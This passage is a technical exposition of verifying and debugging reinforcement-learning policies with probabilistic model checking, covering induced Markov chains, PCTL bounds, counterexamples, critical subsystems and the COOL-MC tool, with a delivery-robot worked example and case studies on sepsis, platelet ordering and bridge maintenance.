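# Debugging and repairing reinforcement-learning policies with probabilistic counterexamples

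## Policies, Markov models and what a probabilistic counterexample is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, with numerical rewards as feedback. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. A high reward does not guarantee safe behaviour. A policy rewarded mostly for speed may take a risky shortcut thousands of times during training and still earn a high average reward.

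Probabilistic model checking can calculate that risk exactly. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the environment, combines it with the trained policy, and runs a probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm, to compute how likely the combination is to end in a dangerous state. If the probability is too high, a probabilistic counterexample isolates a part of the behaviour that breaks the safety requirement by itself. The engineer can then search that part for the decisions at fault and repair them.

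According to *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Tingting Han and Joost-Pieter Katoen were the first to define counterexamples for probabilistic systems, in 2007. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) developed the definition in full, and *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) surveyed the methods that followed. This early work was not specific to machine learning, but it applies to trained policies because a policy and a model of its environment together form the kind of probabilistic system it covers.

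### The environment model

The environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions available in each state. For every state and available action, it gives a probability distribution over the next state. States can have labels that describe their properties, and the relevant label here is "unsafe". An MDP for reinforcement learning also has a reward function, which is not used to compute the risk.

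"Markov" means that the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include anything in the past that affects the future. For example, if a robot brakes badly on a wet floor, the state has to include whether the floor is wet.

A small delivery robot will serve as the example. It starts in state s0, where it has only one possible move, which takes 1 minute. With probability 0.6 that move leads to s1, a stretch of dry floor, and with probability 0.4 to s2, a stretch of wet floor. From then on the robot can drive fast or slow:

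| State | Action | Crash | To s3 | Goal | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1 (dry floor) | fast | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| s1 (dry floor) | slow | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 3 |
| s2 (wet floor) | fast | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| s2 (wet floor) | slow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| s3 (wet, near the edge) | fast | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s3 (wet, near the edge) | slow | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |

"Crash" and "goal" are states too. A run that enters either stays there, and "crash" is the only state labelled "unsafe".

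### The policy and the induced Markov chain

A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) gives the two standard forms. A deterministic policy is a function π from states to actions. A stochastic policy is a function from states to probability distributions over actions, and it samples a new action each time it visits a state. A network that takes the highest-scoring action is deterministic, while one that samples from its output is stochastic. In this report, a decision means a state together with the action the policy chooses there.

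These definitions don't depend on what computes the function. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the deterministic definition for language models that choose actions. The function's input matters more. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), which demonstrates a tool for checking trained policies, defines the policy on observations of states. This makes no difference when the observation contains the whole state. But if two states produced the same observation, a deterministic policy would have to choose the same action in both, even if one were much more dangerous.

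Once the policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. What is left of the MDP is the induced Markov chain: the same states, with a single distribution over next states for each. Write Tr(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For a deterministic policy the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′).

For a stochastic policy, *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) obtains the chain by marginalising over the actions, which means averaging their effects, weighted by how often the policy takes each:

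P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

A robot that chose fast or slow with equal probability in s3 would crash there with probability 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.3.

The delivery robot's trained policy is simpler and always drives fast. A policy may well learn to do this if its reward penalizes each minute but penalizes crashes too little. The induced chain consists of the move from s0 and the three "fast" rows of the table.

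### The unsafe probability

The unsafe probability is the probability that a run from the initial state ever reaches an unsafe state. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its steps, and the unsafe probability is the sum of these products over all paths from the initial state that end at their first unsafe state. Paths that continue past that state are left out because their probability is already counted.

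The robot's chain has three such paths:

- s0, s2, crash: 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.08
- s0, s2, s3, crash: 0.4 · 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.02
- s0, s1, crash: 0.6 · 0.02 = 0.012

They add up to 0.112. Listing paths works here because the robot never returns to a state it has left. In a chain with a loop the list can be infinite, and model checkers solve a system of linear equations instead. As Ábrahám and colleagues set it out, each state s gets an unknown p(s), the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there, and one of three equations:

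- p(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- p(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state;
- p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all next states s′, otherwise.

Without the middle case, the system would not have a unique solution. The goal state leads only to itself, so the third equation would be p(goal) = p(goal), which holds for any number. The middle case sets such states to 0 instead.

For the robot, p(crash) = 1 and p(goal) = 0, and the rest follows by working backwards:

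- p(s3) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5
- p(s2) = 0.2 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.25
- p(s1) = 0.02 · 1 + 0.98 · 0 = 0.02
- p(s0) = 0.6 · 0.02 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.012 + 0.1 = 0.112

About one delivery in nine ends in a crash. The equations also give a danger value p(s) for every state s along the way, which the list of paths did not. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues used the same equations on a robot controller learned by reinforcement learning. They based their repair on these values, because the higher p(s) is, the more dangerous it is to visit s.

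### The requirement

Engineers state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for properties of this kind. The formula

P≤λ [F unsafe]

reads "the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state is at most λ". F stands for "eventually", and λ is the safety bound. The delivery robot has λ = 0.05. Since 0.112 is greater than 0.05, its trained policy violates the requirement.

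"Eventually" has no time limit, so it suits a delivery that ends in success or failure much better than a machine that runs indefinitely. If the machine has at least some fixed chance of failing every hour, however small, the probability that it fails at some point is 1, and no bound below 1 can hold. PCTL has a step-bounded version of the operator for such cases. For example, *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) bounds the probability that an agent enters an unsafe area within 64 steps.

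### Why one bad run refutes nothing

In ordinary model checking, without probabilities, one path to a bad state refutes a requirement such as "the system never reaches a bad state", and an engineer can replay that path step by step. A crash report, or a path in the model that ends in a crash, does not by itself refute a probability bound, because a robot that meets the bound of 0.05 exactly still crashes on average once in twenty deliveries. For example, the path s0, s1, crash has probability 0.012, which does not show whether the total probability of a crash exceeds 0.05.

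A bound of zero is the exception, because "the robot crashes with probability 0" is false if even one path of positive probability leads to a crash. For this reason, Han and colleagues treat requirements with bounds of 0 or 1 as ordinary non-probabilistic ones.

For every other bound, the paths that show a violation must have enough total probability. Han and colleagues use the word "evidence" for a single finite path that contributes to the violation, and define a counterexample as a set of such paths whose total probability exceeds the bound. With λ = 0.05, the robot's path s0, s2, crash is a counterexample on its own because its probability is 0.08. The other two paths also end in crashes, but they are not a counterexample because their total probability is only 0.032.

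A looser bound takes more paths to exceed. If λ were 0.09, no single path would exceed it, but two pairs would, with probabilities 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and 0.08 + 0.012 = 0.092. Both pairs are minimal counterexamples, since no smaller set exceeds 0.09. The first is also what Han and colleagues call a smallest counterexample, the minimal counterexample with the highest probability. At λ = 0.1, the first pair only equals the bound, so the counterexample needs all three paths.

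A finite set of paths is always enough to show that an "at most λ" requirement is violated. If the probabilities of infinitely many paths add up to more than λ, the running sum exceeds λ after finitely many paths. This argument fails for "strictly less than" requirements. Ábrahám and colleagues give a chain that stays in its first state with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to the target. It reaches the target with probability 1, which violates "less than 1", yet the probabilities of any finite set of its paths sum to less than 1.

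A finite set of paths can still be too large to read. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* analyses a system that repeats a loop and, in each round, has a probability ε of leaving it for the bad state. The probability that it has failed after n rounds is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001 and a safety bound of 0.05, a counterexample needs 513 paths that differ only in how many times they go round the loop. The problem also occurs outside toy models. Han and colleagues examined a protocol by which computers in a ring elect a leader, and found that the number of paths in a counterexample can grow doubly exponentially in the protocol's parameters.

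### Critical subsystems

Instead of listing paths, a counterexample can give the part of the chain that they run through. A critical subsystem is a subset of the chain's states and transitions, including the initial state, within which the probability of reaching an unsafe state already exceeds λ. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues proposed using these subsystems as counterexamples in place of path sets, for both Markov chains and MDPs, in *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models*. In the loop example, the few states on the loop and the bad state replace the 513 paths.

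The transitions that stay in the subsystem keep their original probabilities. In the robot's chain, the states s0, s2 and crash form a critical subsystem for λ = 0.05, because the move from s0 to s2 has probability 0.4 and the crash from s2 has probability 0.2, which gives 0.08. The calculation treats the remaining 0.6 at s0 and 0.8 at s2 as leading to a safe dead end. Every path in the subsystem is also a path of the full chain, with the same probability, so the full chain's unsafe probability is at least 0.08, which proves that it exceeds λ. Scaling the remaining probabilities up to sum to 1 would invalidate this proof, because the paths would no longer have the same probabilities as in the full chain.

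A critical subsystem can represent any number of passes through a loop without extra states. One example in Ábrahám and colleagues is a chain of nine states with a probability bound of 0.3. Four of the states are enough for a critical subsystem, and because two of them form a cycle, the subsystem contains infinitely many paths, with a total probability of 1/3. For subsystems, minimality refers to the number of states, and a minimal subsystem need not contain a minimal set of paths.

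Subsystems have another advantage for debugging: a memoryless deterministic policy makes one decision per state, so a list of states also gives a list of decisions to inspect. A decision on the list is not necessarily wrong. State s0, for example, belongs to every critical subsystem of the robot's chain, but the robot has no choice there. Identifying the decisions at fault is therefore a separate task from computing subsystems, and each task has its own methods.

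### "This policy is unsafe" and "some policy is unsafe"

The formula P≤λ [F unsafe] means different things for an induced Markov chain and an MDP. On an induced Markov chain, it applies to one trained policy. On an MDP, where the choices are still open, it holds only if every policy satisfies the bound, so a model checker compares λ with the maximum probability over all policies. PCTL's numerical queries also differ between models with and without choices. PRISM's *The P operator* documents P=? for the probability in a model without choices, and Pmin=? and Pmax=? for the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can produce.

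For a trained policy, a counterexample is a set of paths or a critical subsystem of the induced chain. For an MDP, Ábrahám and colleagues define a counterexample as a policy together with a counterexample for the chain it induces. This can be any policy, including one that nobody has trained or would deploy. Searching the memoryless deterministic policies is enough to find the maximum probability, because one of them always attains it.

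The two claims are easy to confuse in the delivery robot example because the trained policy happens to be the worst one possible. Driving fast is the more dangerous choice in each of s1, s2 and s3, so the maximum over all policies is the same 0.112. For a robot that always drives slowly, p(s3) = 0.1, p(s2) = 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 and p(s1) = 0.01, hence p(s0) = 0.6 · 0.01 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.01, which is well within the bound of 0.05. The MDP still violates the bound because fast driving remains available. A counterexample for the MDP would consist of decisions that the slow robot never makes, so using it to debug that robot would mean fixing faults the robot does not have.

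Both readings appear in research on learning systems. Zhou and Li use the policy-level one. Their agent learns from 10,000 expert demonstrations in an 8-by-8 grid. All of the demonstrations avoid the unsafe cells, but the learned policy enters them within 64 steps with probability 82.6%. Zhou and Li's counterexamples are sets of paths in the learned policy's Markov chain. Using these, the same method finds a policy that lowers the probability to 19.0%, which meets the bound of 20%. The bound would still fail after the repair if it were read as a claim about the MDP, because the 82.6% policy remains possible in the grid whatever the agent learns.

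Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, take the MDP-level reading. They require the bound to hold "under any possible policy", and their counterexample is a minimal sub-model of the MDP. This suits their purpose of steering an agent that is still learning. The agent's policy changes from one episode to the next, so a sub-model that shows how some policy could go wrong is useful for practice even if the current policy would act otherwise. They also bias the search towards actions that the agent is more likely to select, so that the counterexample is closer to the failures that are likely to occur. For a finished policy, the counterexample should come from the induced chain.

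If a trained policy violates the bound, so does the MDP, and the policy together with its path set proves it. The MDP can also violate the bound when the trained policy does not. Neither violation settles whether a safe policy exists, which depends on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. For a trained policy that schedules maintenance on three bridges, Gross reports a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement over 20 years, against a theoretical minimum of 0%. Better decisions could therefore remove all of the risk within the model, whose deterioration rates Gross describes as artificial. For the delivery robot, the minimum is the slow policy's 0.01, so a bound of 0.05 can be met. Every policy would violate a bound of 0.005, and only a change to the robot or its route could help.

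## Composing the trained policy with an environment model and checking it

The delivery robot's induced chain is small enough to write out by hand, but a program has to build the chain when the policy is a neural network and the model has a million states. COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez published in 2022, builds it by connecting reinforcement-learning code to the model checker Storm. It takes a trained policy, an MDP and a PCTL requirement, and returns the probability for that policy.

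### Writing the model and training the policy

COOL-MC reads MDPs in the PRISM language. A PRISM model declares variables, and each combination of their values is a state. Commands describe the transitions. Each command has an action name, a condition that fixes where the action is available, and a list of probabilities with the change that each one brings about. The delivery robot looks like this:

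```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..5] init 0;   // 4 = crash, 5 = goal
  [go]   s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.4:(s'=2);
  [fast] s=1 -> 0.02:(s'=4) + 0.98:(s'=5);
  [slow] s=1 -> 0.01:(s'=4) + 0.99:(s'=5);
  [fast] s=2 -> 0.2:(s'=4) + 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.7:(s'=5);
  [slow] s=2 -> 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.9:(s'=5);
  [fast] s=3 -> 0.5:(s'=4) + 0.5:(s'=5);
  [slow] s=3 -> 0.1:(s'=4) + 0.9:(s'=5);
  [end]  s>=4 -> 1.0:(s'=s);
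endmodule
label "unsafe" = s=4;
```

Here s' is the value of s after the step, and the last command keeps the robot in the crash or goal state. A model for training also needs a rewards block, which this listing omits.

The policy can train in the same model. COOL-MC wraps it as an environment for OpenAI Gym, a common interface for reinforcement-learning code, and simulates it one step at a time, so training never needs the whole MDP in memory. An engineer can also train in a separate Gym environment and write the PRISM model only for the check. Gross and his co-authors did this for Frozen Lake, a benchmark in which an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The check showed that after 100,000 training episodes, the agent still fell into the water with probability 0.18. It could fall in from only one state, where the policy chose to move left.

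### Building the induced chain

The builder starts at the initial state and applies these steps to each state s that it reaches:

1. If s is already in the chain, or has no bearing on the requirement, go back and continue with the next state.
2. Add s to the chain, with its labels.
3. Convert s into the network's input format and query the network for an action a.
4. For every next state s′ with Tr(s, a, s′) > 0, copy that probability into the chain and apply step 1 to s′.

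When no states are left, Storm receives the finished chain and computes the probability.

For the delivery robot, the builder goes from s0 to s1 and s2. In s1 the network returns "fast", so the builder copies the two transitions of the "fast" command and skips the "slow" command. It does the same in s2 and s3. The finished chain has all six MDP states but only 11 of the MDP's 17 transitions, including the loops at crash and goal.

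The builder uses the network only to get one action for each state in the chain. Because the chain is finite, these actions form a finite table, so the check is exact for a network of any size or architecture, although a larger network takes longer to query.

The chain's size also depends on the requirement. In his study of three bridges, Gross reports 27,856 states for the probability that a bridge fails, 13,766 for the probability that it reaches critical condition, and 5,174 for poor condition. Bridges pass through poor and critical condition before they fail, so the builder can stop earlier for those two requirements. A chain built for one requirement may therefore lack states that another needs.

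### Scale, and where the time goes

The main scale test in the 2022 paper is a collision-avoidance task, in which an agent and two obstacles move on a square grid. Gross and his co-authors ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Grid | MDP transitions | Chain transitions | Chain states | Build (s) | Check (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10×10 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
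| 11×11 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| 12×12 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

Storm alone ran out of memory on the 10×10 MDP. Fixing the policy left about a quarter of the transitions, as expected when the agent has four actions and the policy uses one of them in each state. The number of states fell only slightly, from 1,077,628 to 1,000,000. Three objects on 100 cells can be arranged in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways, so the policy apparently reached every arrangement.

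Another policy can reach far fewer states. In the documentation for a later branch of the code, Gross reports a run on the same 10×10 grid in which the chain had only 100,000 states and took 96 seconds to build. That is the expected number of states if the agent never leaves a single row or column. The reduction in states therefore depends on how much of the environment the policy visits, and a policy that reaches every state reduces only the number of transitions.

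These runs measured the expected number of steps until a collision (471 on the 10×10 grid), not a probability. According to the appendix, Gross and his co-authors also trained the collision policy with settings that correspond to a 5×5 grid without slipping. The figures are therefore good evidence of the grid sizes the tool could handle in 2022, but only weak evidence of how well a policy can avoid collisions on the larger grids.

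On the 10×10 grid, building took almost 14 times as long as checking. For each of the million states, the builder spends about 3 milliseconds preparing the input, running the network, and computing the successors of the chosen action. Checking is a numerical calculation on a stored table of probabilities, which Storm does very efficiently and without running the network.

A 2024 comparison shows how much time the policy queries and the step-by-step construction add. On a smaller version of the collision task, Storm built and checked the full MDP of 15,625 states in 2 seconds. Building a chain with the same number of states from a trained policy and checking it took 1,325 seconds.

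The tool built the 12×12 chain, but the check then failed for lack of memory. Build time matters most for repair, because any change to the network can change its action in any state, so the engineer has to rebuild the chain after each one.

### Stochastic policies

The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled a stochastic policy by taking its most probable action in every state, which can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the delivery robot in s3 drives slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. The most probable action is "slow", which crashes with probability 0.1. The robot's actual probability of crashing from s3 is 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.26.

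Gross and Helge Spieker corrected this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method has three steps:

1. Build the part of the MDP that the policy can reach, keeping every action to which it gives a probability above zero.
2. Merge the actions in each state into one distribution over next states, using the weighted average introduced earlier.
3. Check the resulting chain with Storm.

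They compared the two methods on policies trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In Crazy Climber, a simplified Atari game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects, the collision probability was 0 using only the most probable actions and 1 using the full stochastic policy. This is probably because the query had no time limit, so even rarely chosen actions eventually cause a collision. In the other two environments, the two methods gave the same results to the reported precision.

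The exact treatment takes longer because more states become reachable. The Crazy Climber chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the total time rose from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

The right method depends on how the policy will run. If the deployed system samples its actions, the check has to include every action it could sample. If it always takes the top action, the deterministic chain is the correct model. The 2026 studies below also train with PPO but define the policy as deterministic, so their results apply to a system that always takes the top action.

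### The minimum over all policies

A high unsafe probability can mean that the policy is bad or that the task is dangerous whatever the policy does. To tell these apart, the engineer needs the minimum unsafe probability over all policies, which PRISM and Storm compute from the MDP with the query Pmin=? [F "unsafe"]. The calculation resembles the one for a chain, except that each state takes the action with the lowest risk:

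p_min(s) = minₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · p_min(s′)

As before, unsafe states get the value 1. States from which some policy can avoid every unsafe state get the value 0.

In the delivery robot's state s2, for example, driving fast gives an unsafe probability of 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.21 and driving slowly gives 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, so p_min(s2) = 0.01. Driving slowly is also safer in s1 and s3, so a robot that always drives slowly achieves the minimum from s0, which is 0.01.

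No policy can have an unsafe probability below 0.01, so the other 0.102 of the trained policy's 0.112 comes from its choices. Repairing the policy can work because the safety bound of 0.05 lies between 0.01 and 0.112. If the minimum were above the bound, no repair could work, so the engineer should compute the minimum before looking for bad decisions.

Three studies from 2026, all by Gross, show how different the answers can be:

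| Unsafe event | Trained policy | Minimum | Chain states | MDP states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis patient dies | 0.1249 | 0.1249 | 717 | 717 |
| Platelets run out within 200 steps | 0.029 | about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 5,209 | 1,684,220 |
| Platelet store fills up within 200 steps | 0.0105 | 0 | 5,115 | 1,684,220 |
| A bridge fails within 20 years | 0.0355 | 0 | 27,856 | 156,579 |

The sepsis model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark derived from about 17,000 hospital records. Its states are groups of similar patients, and its 25 actions combine five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Over all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The trained policy reaches 0.8751, so none of its 12.5% death probability is avoidable within the model.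 Every policy would fail a requirement that the death probability be at most 10%, so searching for the decisions at fault would waste time.

Gross first trained the network to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. This result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds the optimum by itself. The case is still a useful test of the method because the correct answer was known in advance.

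Gross trained a policy to order blood platelets, which expire after about five days. It can order up to 30 units a day from Monday to Friday, without knowing how many the hospitals will need, and none at weekends. Each day in the model has an ordering step and a demand step. The policy runs out of platelets within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 0.029. Almost all of this risk is avoidable in the model, because the best possible policy runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion.

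Gross also used PCTL's "until" operator to examine how stockouts happen. With probability 0.015, the stock stays at five units or more until it drops straight to zero. About half of all stockouts therefore happen without a period of low stock that could warn the staff.

When there are two requirements, an engineer has to check that a single policy can satisfy both bounds, because a low minimum for each does not guarantee this. For example, larger orders make a stockout less likely but can fill the store.

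The bridge policy decides each year how much maintenance three bridges get, from a budget of 10 units that refills every four years. Its failure probability of 0.0355 would satisfy a bound of 0.05, which Gross uses as a sample requirement, but the minimum is 0, so the policy could still be much better. Whether the improvement is worth the effort also depends on cost, which the minimum ignores. Gross analyses one trained policy per study, so the gaps between the policies' results and the minimums describe those policies, not what PPO typically achieves. The gaps also don't show how realistic the models are.

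Computing the minimum unsafe probability requires the whole MDP, which the chain was built to avoid. For the 10×10 collision task, the MDP was too large for Storm. An engineer can still check a deliberately cautious policy. If it satisfies the bound, the bound is achievable, because the minimum can't be higher than any particular policy's unsafe probability. If it fails, another policy might still satisfy the bound. A smaller version of the model can also help show where the unavoidable risk comes from, but its minimum may not hold for the full model.

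### Simulation and abstraction

Statistical model checking avoids building the chain. It simulates the policy many times and counts the runs that reach an unsafe state. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence at least 1 − δ if the number of runs n satisfies

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a probability with an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, regardless of how many states the model has. This would easily be enough to show that the delivery robot's 0.112 exceeds 0.05. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. Rare events can require even more runs. Simulating the best possible platelet policy would take about 3 billion runs, on average, to produce a single stockout.

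MoGym, a 2022 toolbox built on the Modest modelling tools, trains policies on formal models and checks them by simulation. Simulation suits models whose chains are too large to store, environments that exist only as a simulator, and policies with memory, since the simulator can keep track of that memory during a run. It needs runs that end or a requirement with a time limit. It gives an estimate for one policy from one starting point, but not the minimum over all policies or the danger value of every state, which are both useful for repair.

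Gross contrasts his sepsis results with earlier work that estimated the value of a treatment policy statistically from hospital records. Unlike those estimates, his probabilities have no sampling error, but they are exact only for the model, which itself comes from hospital records.

When states are continuous, such as positions or speeds, a builder cannot query the network in all of them because there are infinitely many. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed a method for this case, which Gross and Spieker summarise. It divides the continuous space into regions and treats each region as one state of a finite model. A stochastic policy can give different action probabilities at different points of a region, so the 2022 version of the method stores an interval for each probability. It finds these intervals by encoding the network as an optimisation problem. The method then produces lower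 and upper bounds on the unsafe probability, and if they are too far apart, it splits regions and tries again.

Such bounds hold for every point in a region, which a check on a coarse grid of sample states can't guarantee. However, the method has to analyse the network's internals, and Gross and Spieker write that it scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. It therefore suits a small network that controls a system with known continuous dynamics. COOL-MC suits discrete problems and works with networks of any size. For a large network with continuous inputs, an engineer can write a smaller discrete model and check the policy there, as Gross suggests in the bridge study. The probabilities then hold only for the discrete model, but any unusual behaviour the check finds may well occur in the original environment too.

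### How a check can go wrong

Storm computes the correct answer for whatever chain it receives, so a mistake in the inputs produces a precise but wrong number.

**Wrong labels.** Suppose the robot's model had a separate state for a crash on dry floor, and the modeller forgot to label it "unsafe". The check would return 0.1 instead of 0.112, which looks plausible. The modeller could catch the error by adding up the probabilities of all possible endings. Every delivery ends in a crash or at the goal, so the two probabilities should sum to 1, but the probability of reaching the goal is 0.888, which gives a sum of only 0.988.

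A correct label can also be the wrong one for the question. In an example from COOL-MC's documentation, the training command for a smart-grid policy tracks the probability of a blackout, but the verification command checks for too much energy in the network. Reading the verification result, 0.99, as the probability of a blackout would be a serious mistake.

**Policies with memory.** COOL-MC supports only memoryless policies. If a network also uses its earlier inputs, its action in a state depends on how it reached that state, which a single query per state can't capture. The query still returns an action, so the error isn't obvious. Adding the relevant history to the state fixes this. For example, if the robot drives slowly for the rest of a delivery after any skid, the model needs a variable that records whether it has skidded. Each such variable multiplies the number of possible states.

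The network needs its inputs in the same order, units and encoding as in training. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM model, so the engineer has to make them match. In the sepsis study, PRISM identifies each state by a single integer, which COOL-MC converts into 47 clinical measurements before querying the network.

A mismatch can make a safe policy fail the check. Suppose a robot drives fast on dry floor and slowly on wet floor, so its unsafe probability is 0.6 · 0.02 + 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.016. If the model swapped the codes for wet and dry, the robot would appear to drive slowly on dry floor and fast on wet floor, and the check would return 0.6 · 0.01 + 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.106. The engineer would then start repairing decisions that the policy never makes. The engineer can test for this by simulating the policy in its original training environment and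 comparing the crash rate with the checked probability. A difference much larger than the sampling error points to a mismatch.

A deployed system sometimes has less precise inputs than the model. COOL-MC can handle this by grouping feature values. If a taxi's gauge can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the network would choose at any of those levels. This leaves a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probabilities possible under the remaining choices.

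A network can choose an action that the model doesn't allow in the current state. For example, the bridge model allows only maintenance that fits the remaining budget. If the policy picks something too expensive, the simulator silently replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. Under the study's naming scheme, that should be "do nothing" on all three bridges, which costs nothing.

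How often this happens is hard to tell from the published results. The policy's most common choice, made in 33.6% of the chain's states, costs 4 units. If the policy made that choice every year, it would spend 8 of its 10 units in two years and couldn't afford it in the third. Gross reports that the policy chooses "do nothing" on all three bridges in none of the states, but those labels record what the network chose, which may differ from what the model carried out. Rejected actions cost nothing, so they could also partly explain the very low probability of using up the budget, about 1 in a million.

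A silent replacement is a serious problem for debugging because a counterexample could attribute an action to the network that it didn't choose. The deployed system may also handle an unavailable choice differently, perhaps by taking the network's second choice or stopping with an error. The documentation recommends that, where possible, every action be available in every state, and COOL-MC can penalize unavailable choices during training. An engineer can also label each state where a replacement occurs and have Storm compute the probability of reaching one. If that probability isn't negligible, the model should use the same replacement rule as the deployed system.

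### What COOL-MC returns

COOL-MC's published descriptions do not list counterexamples among its outputs. The four features in the Gross software release of 2022 are a training simulator, the model builder, abstractions of models and policies, and bounds for policies that allow several actions. In the 2026 studies, the algorithm returns whether the requirement holds and with what probability. The later branch's documentation doesn't list an option for counterexamples either.

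Finding a critical subsystem therefore takes a separate program or an extension of the tool. The induced chain already contains the states, transition probabilities and unsafe labels needed. COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the network chose there, so someone debugging the policy can inspect the decision at any state in the subsystem.

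## Finding the states and actions responsible for the unsafe probability

The check of the delivery robot gives an unsafe probability of 0.112, more than twice the bound of 0.05. A counterexample narrows the search for the decisions responsible to a part of the induced chain that breaks the bound by itself. Comparing the policy's choices in that part with the other available actions then shows which decisions are worth changing.

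### From a counterexample to a list of decisions

An engineer can build a counterexample by collecting paths to unsafe states, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the bound. Finding these paths is a shortest-path problem. If a transition of probability P has length −ln P, multiplying probabilities along a path corresponds to adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest. Standard k-shortest-paths algorithms then return the paths from most to least probable.

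The robot's three crash paths have lengths of about 2.5, 3.9 and 4.4. The shortest (s0, s2, crash) has probability 0.08, so the search stops after one path. To turn the path into a list of decisions, the engineer writes down the network's action in each state that has more than one available action. State s0 has a single move and the run ends at the crash, so the only decision is "fast in s2". The engineer can turn a critical subsystem into a list of decisions in the same way.

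If the policy keeps every listed decision, the paths in the counterexample keep their probabilities and the policy still violates the bound. Every successful repair therefore changes at least one of the listed decisions. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about the commands of a PRISM model. However, changing only one listed decision may not be enough.

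Deleting a state and checking the chain again shows whether every counterexample contains that state. Without s2, the robot's unsafe probability is 0.012, which is below the bound of 0.05, so every counterexample for that bound contains s2. Without s3, the probability is 0.092, which is still above the bound, so some counterexamples don't contain s3.

### The mixed-integer program

Adding paths one at a time doesn't guarantee the smallest critical subsystem. Wimmer and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ji and Filieri adapted the program for agents that are still learning. Their version gives every transition of the MDP its own label ℓ and uses these variables:

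- x(ℓ) is 1 if transition ℓ belongs to the counterexample and 0 if not.
- π(s, a) is 1 if the solver selects action a in state s and 0 if not.
- p(s) is a number no larger than the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s inside the counterexample.
- c(s, a, s′) is the contribution to p(s) of the transition from s to s′ under action a.

The solver minimises

Σ ω(ℓ) · x(ℓ) − ½ · ω₀ · p(s0),

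where ω(ℓ) is the weight of transition ℓ and ω₀ is a constant. The main constraints are:

1. p(s0) > λ, so the result violates the bound.
2. p(s) = 1 for every unsafe state.
3. Σₐ π(s, a) ≤ 1 and p(s) ≤ Σₐ π(s, a) for every other state. The solver selects at most one action per state, and a state without an action contributes nothing.
4. c(s, a, s′) ≤ x(ℓ) and c(s, a, s′) ≤ Tr(s, a, s′) · p(s′). A transition outside the counterexample contributes nothing, and one inside it contributes at most its probability times the danger of the next state.
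5. p(s) ≤ 1 − π(s, a) + Σ c(s, a, s′), summed over all next states s′. If the solver selects a, then p(s) is at most the sum of the contributions. If it doesn't, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the constraint has no effect.

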